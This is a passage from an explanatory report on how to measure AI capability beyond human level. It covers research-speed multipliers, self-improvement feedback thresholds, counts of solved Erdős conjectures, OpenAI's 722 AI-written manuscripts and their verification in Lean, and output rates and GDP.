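| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The last few percent matter most. Going from a share of 1% to 26% raises the highest possible multiplier only from 1.01 to 1.35, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 to 100. So a fast-rising share needn't mean much faster research yet, and a small rise near the end could mean a great deal. (The 26% row is not an estimate for Anthropic, since its index doesn't show how long each task would have taken without AI.)

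Anthropic has already run into this effect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

Some critics argue from Amdahl's law that multipliers like 25 are impossible. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, they say, research can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI can also make the work better. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it, but AI chooses experiments that are each three times as informative. Research then progresses three times as fast, even if nobody saves a minute. The formula becomes

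m = q / (1 − s + s/k)

where q is how much more each experiment contributes. This is a good reply as far as it goes. It shows that the time people spend on today's tasks doesn't set a ceiling, but it makes the highest multipliers depend on q, which is the hardest part to estimate.

Their own estimate for the superhuman coder, a multiplier of 5, depends on changes of this kind. They assume that coding goes about 100 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that speedup alone would give a multiplier of 5 only if coding took up about 81% of the process. Their estimate rests mainly on the assumption that faster coding would let a company reorganise its research, for example by giving all its computing power to the most promising project for a while, running smaller experiments and catching bugs before they waste a run.

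### More researchers, harder problems

Adding researchers brings diminishing returns too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model by the economist Charles Jones, which one can write as

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much computing power to train. L is research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps, and β sets how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

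If λ is ½ and computing power is fixed, progress grows as the square root of labour. Ten times the labour then gives √10 ≈ 3.2 times the progress. A multiplier of 25 would require 625 times the labour, and a multiplier of 2,000 would require four million times. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures are close to this rule. They estimate that superhuman AI researchers supplying 30 × 30 = 900 times the labour would make 7 × 3 = 21 times the progress, before counting any gain in quality, while the rule gives √900 = 30 times.

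Because of the second exponent, β, the multiplier can be high even when progress looks no faster than it did years ago. Suppose β is also ½ and a company suddenly gets ten times the research labour. Efficiency at first grows 3.2 times as fast as before. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, the remaining improvements are 3.2 times as hard to find, so growth is back at its old rate. The multiplier is still 3.2, because a team without the extra labour would now progress at less than a third of the old rate.

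Software is also only part of AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in the computing power used for training. If that half continued at its usual pace, a software multiplier of 5 would make overall progress (5 + 1)/2 = 3 times as fast, and doubling overall progress would require a software multiplier of 3.

### Trials, surveys and trends

The most direct way to measure a speed-up is a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran one in 2025, with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects the developers knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, a multiplier of about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, a multiplier of 1.25, which is about 1.5 times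 the measured value.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI. The interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR didn't trust either figure, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI's help with. The true speed-up was probably larger, but METR couldn't tell from the experiment by how much.

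Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how long people take on coding tasks, which are one part of AI research. Surveys can ask about a person's whole output, but the answers are impressions. Cunningham and colleagues note that METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported roughly 4 times when the company surveyed them for the system card, or safety report, of Claude Mythos Preview, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Correcting for an error as large as the one in the 2025 trial would reduce it to about 2.7, though nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff misjudge by the same factor.

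Surveys have nonetheless played a large part in decisions about safety. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

Anthropic also applies a test that resembles a multiplier, based on whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the rate of progress. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, it concluded that the model didn't meet this test. Requiring the doubling to be sustained is useful because one unusually good model could double the pace for a few months. But the result is again a yes or a no, so it doesn't distinguish a tripling from a hundredfold rise.

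Researchers can also look for a speed-up in benchmark results. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls an upward curve in these results the clearest signal. He finds that AI researchers are noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

A jump in results can have other causes, as the debate over Claude Mythos Preview shows. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that the model marked much faster progress, but acknowledges that the gain may have come from the model's larger size. In that case, the pace could fall again once computing power returned to its trend. The argument also relies partly on Anthropic's own calculation of the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ramez Naam adjusted that score to match publicly available ones and found a less impressive jump. The post cites his analysis without having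 verified it, and notes that at least one of his values, for Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match the public figure. Neither analysis isolates how much AI contributed to the research behind the model, which is necessary for calculating a multiplier.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks in general can show how capable a model is, but that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much the model speeds up AI development.

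### When faster research feeds itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI. Whether this loop would keep accelerating without more people or computing power depends, according to Cunningham and colleagues, on the product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per point of ability) × (points of ability gained from better algorithms)

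The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, research effort therefore has to double each time efficiency doubles. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimate from past models that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

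Those 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, a gain of roughly 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from the 4-fold increase that Anthropic's staff reported, assuming that AI gave no clear benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so the gain per point is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and computing power. The gain over those 16 points would have to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

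The result depends most on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement each year but also cite an estimate of tenfold, and Genewein and colleagues cite one of sixfold. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold changes as follows.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
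|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% from Anthropic's staff would be enough with the highest estimate. METR's survey figures of 1.4 to 2 times would give a gain per point of only about 2% to 4%, which is too low in every row. Cunningham and colleagues seem likely to be right that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but mainly because the 4-fold figure is probably inflated. They expect the gain per point to be rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

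It would also be hard to tell when the threshold was crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar condition, concludes that AI development could become self-amplifying before any acceleration was visible, and that rapid progress can happen without self-amplification. A self-sustaining loop also need not lead to infinite growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date, and finds that the time each cycle takes is pivotal. If each new model makes the next one arrive sooner but training still takes months, training time limits the pace.

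A multiplier for AI research also measures ability in only one field. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI might get much better at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making training code more efficient, and remain mediocre at running a clinic. The multiplier for AI research would be high while a multiplier for medical research stayed near 1. One could calculate a separate multiplier for each field, as DeepMind's profiles do for mental faculties, and none would have a cap.

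### The years without AI

Every research-speed multiplier divides progress with AI by progress without it. Researchers can observe at least part of the progress with AI, but they have to guess how much there would be without it.

It was easy to find researchers working without AI when few used it, but METR's second trial shows how quickly that changed. Those who do agree to work without AI may be out of practice. AI also changes what work researchers choose to do. A team that lets AI run 500 small experiments overnight wouldn't have planned that many otherwise, so there is no sensible answer to how long the experiments would have taken by hand.

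Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition is also hard to apply because it compares the company with an imagined project without AI. That project has the staff the company would have hired if past growth had continued. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and would have had 2,000 if AI hadn't made new recruits unnecessary. If its research goes 4 times as fast as those 1,000 people could manage alone, and progress grows as the square root of labour, the multiplier is 4/√2 ≈ 2.8. An outsider who didn't know how many people the company would have hired without AI couldn't tell whether the multiplier was 4 or 2.8. They must also decide which uses of AI to forbid in the project without AI. The definition still allows that project to use models in a fixed role, such as producing training data, and Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that these rules "seem inelegant".

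The problem gets worse as the multiplier rises. At m = 1.3, a company could have one team work without AI for a few months and compare results. At m = 250, that team would need 250 years to match one year of AI-assisted progress. Evaluators could only estimate how long people would have taken, and the enormous ranges in the forecast above suggest that such estimates may be very unreliable.

Like task lengths, multipliers stop working where people could never succeed, because dividing by zero human progress gives infinity. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they aren't sure how to handle this. In their scenario the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, and they suggest reading such a number loosely, as an average over some fields where AI is 1,000 times as fast and others where people would never get there. But an average that includes infinite values isn't finite, so calculating one couldn't produce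 a figure like 1,000,000.

Comparing each AI with its predecessor could avoid the problem of the missing baseline. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see randomised trials that measure the benefit of extra ability. AI companies could run these by giving some teams the newest model and others the previous one, so nobody would have to give up AI. If each of five successive models made research 1.2 times as fast as the model before it did, the last would make research 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times as fast as it was at the starting point.

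The errors would multiply too. If each of the five comparisons came out 10% too high, the final figure would be about 61% too high (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The teams would also have to work separately, so that the team with the older model couldn't use the other team's discoveries. Each comparison would have to last long enough for better choices of experiment to improve the results, which could take longer than the few months before the next model arrives.

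## Counting results: solved problems, finished work and output rates

Evaluators can measure an AI system by counting what it produces, such as theorems proved, programs released or faults repaired. Unlike a research-speed multiplier, this doesn't require a guess about how far people would have got without AI. Dividing the number of checked, finished results by the time taken gives an output rate. A system that produces twice as much in the same time gets twice the score, whether or not any person could have done the work.

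### Faster training code

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

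Suppose the original code takes 100 minutes to run.

| | Speed-up | New running time | Time saved | Score clipped at the human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 times | 33 minutes | 67% | 75% |
| Skilled person | 4 times | 25 minutes | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times | 1.9 minutes | 98% | 100% |

The human result is 4 on the speed-up scale, which continues past that point. The clipped score would rate Mythos Preview the same as the person. Time saved is also capped, at 100%, regardless of human performance. If the next model doubled Mythos Preview's speed-up from 52 to 104 times, the time saved would rise only from 98% to 99%.

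The mark at 4 is the speed-up one person can achieve in a working day, and a team with a month would probably do better. The task also limits the possible speed-up, because any computer needs some minimum time to train the model. If that minimum were 1.5 minutes, no system could exceed a speed-up of about 67.

Another Anthropic experiment, on how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor, has a ceiling built into its scoring. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people recovered about 23% of that gap in a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours for about $18,000, though the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The human result is again only a point on the scale, but the agents' 97% leaves little room for a better system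 to score higher.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Counting how many open problems a system solves is a natural way to measure AI beyond human level, since nobody has solved them yet. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online catalogue of them, which listed 652 as open in August 2026. For a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult, and Epoch AI turned them into 68 conjectures. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

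Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also let Astra make further attempts, many with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the conjectures, each a result worth a paper in a good journal. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The successful attempts cost only $47 to $1,384 each, and most of the money went on failures.

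Companies rarely publish how many problems their systems tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Solving ten problems is much more impressive if a system tried 20 than if it tried 10,000.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, about two months after Epoch AI published the list. Many of the solutions came in a single release by OpenAI. The score can't go above 68, and the maximum may be lower, because some conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. Bloom could draw up a new list from the hundreds of problems still open, but they would differ in difficulty, so a score of 20 on the second list wouldn't mean the same as 20 on the first.

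Even the number of problems solved depends on how one divides them up. Three of the 68 conjectures concern the same question: how many colours it takes to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each conjecture proposes a different one, so proving any of them would settle all three. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier AI agent that resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously solved only four of the seven.

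### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it hadn't released. They cover 372 families of related results, including claimed solutions to several famous problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

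Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct solutions to minor problems and some of the published ones may be wrong. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that a family can include alternative proofs and further consequences of its main result, so 722 is a poor count of discoveries.

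A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formally verified proof.

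Checking was still far from complete in late November. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of 372. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

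Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't comment. Who posed the problems matters for the count, because a system that sets its own can raise its total by choosing easy ones. Bloom's list avoids this, since he chose the problems and every model gets the same ones.

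*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking system, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. An evaluator could score those preprints as zero correct papers out of eleven or as eleven correct main results.

A result can also be correct without being new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website only meant that he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful, but it hadn't solved any new problems.

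### Who can mark the answers?

People can sometimes check an answer that no person could have produced. In Lean, somebody writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The person who runs the check doesn't need to understand the proof, and a proof with a million steps is checked the same way as one with ten, only more slowly.

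Lean can confirm that a proof of the formal theorem is valid, but people still have to check that the theorem means what it is supposed to mean. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's release, in which a manuscript's result is about certain two-dimensional objects but the Lean version leaves out the requirement that they be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges the difference in its notes.

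Such mismatches are fairly common.

- *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean. All of its translations passed Lean's checks, but experts found that 21 of 494 items didn't match the original.
- For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed them. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations.
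- The same paper notes that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections.

Epoch AI reduces this risk by choosing each statement to be proved in advance. Its checker rejects a submission that proves anything else, even a theorem that looks almost identical. A person then only has to read 68 short statements carefully, which is far less work than reading 68 proofs.

Requiring proofs in Lean can also make a system look weaker than it is. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in a plane. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on an advanced theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model could find such a proof and then reach its spending limit while formalising it.

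Other kinds of work have their own checks.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof is valid | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Calculation | A proposed example has the required properties | Whether an example exists, if the system finds none |
| Running the code | The program is fast and passes its tests | How it behaves in untested cases |
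| Experiment | A drug or material works under the conditions tried | Effects that appear later or elsewhere |
| Contest | One system beats another | How much better play could get |
| Later events | A forecast came true | What would have happened if people had acted differently |

Checking by calculation suits problems whose answer is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test. Epoch AI has a separate collection of open problems like this. A program tests each answer, but Epoch AI adds a solution to its published count only after a mathematician confirms it (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems don't fit this format because they ask for a general proof. They also report that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions.

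Where none of these checks is available, experts usually judge the work instead. In the First Proof project, 30 referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three referees for each, which makes 78 to 117 reviews. At that rate, OpenAI's 372 families would need 744 to 1,116 reviews, even if referees read only one manuscript from each. Some of the manuscripts are barely readable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

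AI reviewers can help, but they also miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro had repaired once. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.

When people check the results, their speed limits the measured output rate. Suppose referees can check 100 manuscripts a month from each of two AI systems, and 90% of each system's manuscripts are correct. If one system writes 200 a month and the other writes 20,000, both would score 90 confirmed results a month, so human ability would still cap the measure.

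Several important fields have no quick and decisive way to check an AI's work. If a government follows an AI's advice on pensions, the results take decades to appear, and nobody can rerun those decades with different advice. No experiment settles who is right in ethics or philosophy. Critics can judge a novel, but they disagree, and sales depend on marketing as well as quality. Evaluators can still count the policies, arguments and novels an AI produces, but the count won't show whether they are any good.

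### Activity and output

Activity, such as lines of code, is much easier to count than finished work that somebody uses. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity. It also thinks the 4-fold gain its research staff reported is somewhat high.

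Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap among software developers. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase. If activity in some group rose by the full 180% and releases by 30%, each release would involve 2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.2 times as much activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the releases. But if it had made them much more useful, downloads would probably rise eventually, unless more programs were competing for the same users.

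Proof length is just as misleading. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares Lean proofs from OpenAI's release with those in mathlib, Lean's main library, which people built. Proofs often establish intermediate claims so that later steps can reuse them, which should save space. In OpenAI's collection, 40% of proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. Anyone who counted lines or intermediate claims would therefore give OpenAI's model credit for padding.

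Work on software faults shows why it is better to measure the effect of the work than to count its output. Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security weaknesses in important software, faster than people could repair them, and finding a weakness doesn't make software safer until somebody fixes it. In a different project, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's own systems, and a certain class of errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The drop in errors is better evidence than the number of fixes, because 800 useless changes would have left the error rate unchanged.

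Increases in work can also offset each other. Genewein and colleagues expect that cheap AI could lead both cyberattackers and defenders to use far more of it. Each side might then do a hundred times as much work without changing the number of successful attacks.

### Economic growth

The broadest output rate is that of the whole economy. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year, and economists adjust it for inflation to track how fast it grows. GDP has no maximum based on human ability. An economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, compared with less than three years at 30%. If AI did most of the work and kept improving, growth could in principle keep speeding up long after AI had scored 100% on every test scaled to human performance.

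However, economic growth is a delayed measure of AI, and it could stay near its usual rate for years after AI becomes extraordinarily capable. A system might design an excellent drug in an afternoon, but the drug adds little to GDP until it has passed clinical trials and a factory has started making it. Companies also need time to reorganise around a new technology.

Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks that still need people will become economic bottlenecks. For example, if builders can finish only ten houses a day, an AI that designs a million houses a day leads to no more finished houses than one that designs a thousand.

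Growth also has many causes besides AI, including population, trade, energy prices and recoveries from recession. If a country's growth rises from 2% to 4%, economists have to work out how much of the change came from AI, and they can't observe the same country without it. A rise to 30% would be much harder to explain without AI, so an enormous effect would be easier to detect from growth than a moderate one.

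GDP also counts things at their prices, so a new gambling app can add more to it than a proof that mathematicians had sought for a century. Because OpenAI gave its manuscripts away, they add almost nothing to GDP directly, even if every proof is correct.

### More copies or more intelligence?

The most serious objection to counting results is that a company can raise the count by buying more computers. Suppose System A solves 1% of the problems it attempts and System B solves 20%. If A's owner can afford to attempt 10,000 different problems and B's owner can afford 100, A solves 100 problems and B solves 20, but most people would still call B more intelligent.

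Falling prices have the same effect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much work after two years. Suppose an attempt at a certain problem costs $300 today and a model has a 1% chance of solving it. Two years later, $300 would pay for 16 independent attempts, which would raise the model's chance to about 15%. Its score on a test with a fixed dollar budget would improve although the model hadn't changed.

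But extra attempts can't entirely replace ability. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A thousand independent attempts turn a 1% chance of success into near certainty, but they raise a chance of one in 100,000 to only about 1%. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. A system that solves problems on which weaker systems fail thousands of times has therefore shown an ability that more copies of those systems may never match.

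Someone who wants to know how AI will affect the world also needs to count its total output, including the part that comes from computing power, because the effects depend on what AI does. A new treatment helps a hospital equally whether one brilliant system or a million mediocre ones found it, and a bank has to repair 10,000 security weaknesses however many copies of a system it took to find them.

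Comparing the systems themselves also requires knowing how many attempts each one made and how much computing it used. In Epoch AI's tests, Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures with one attempt at each, at $300 per attempt. This is the result to compare with other models. Astra solved five when Epoch AI spent about eleven times as much, which is closer to what a determined, well-funded user could achieve with it.
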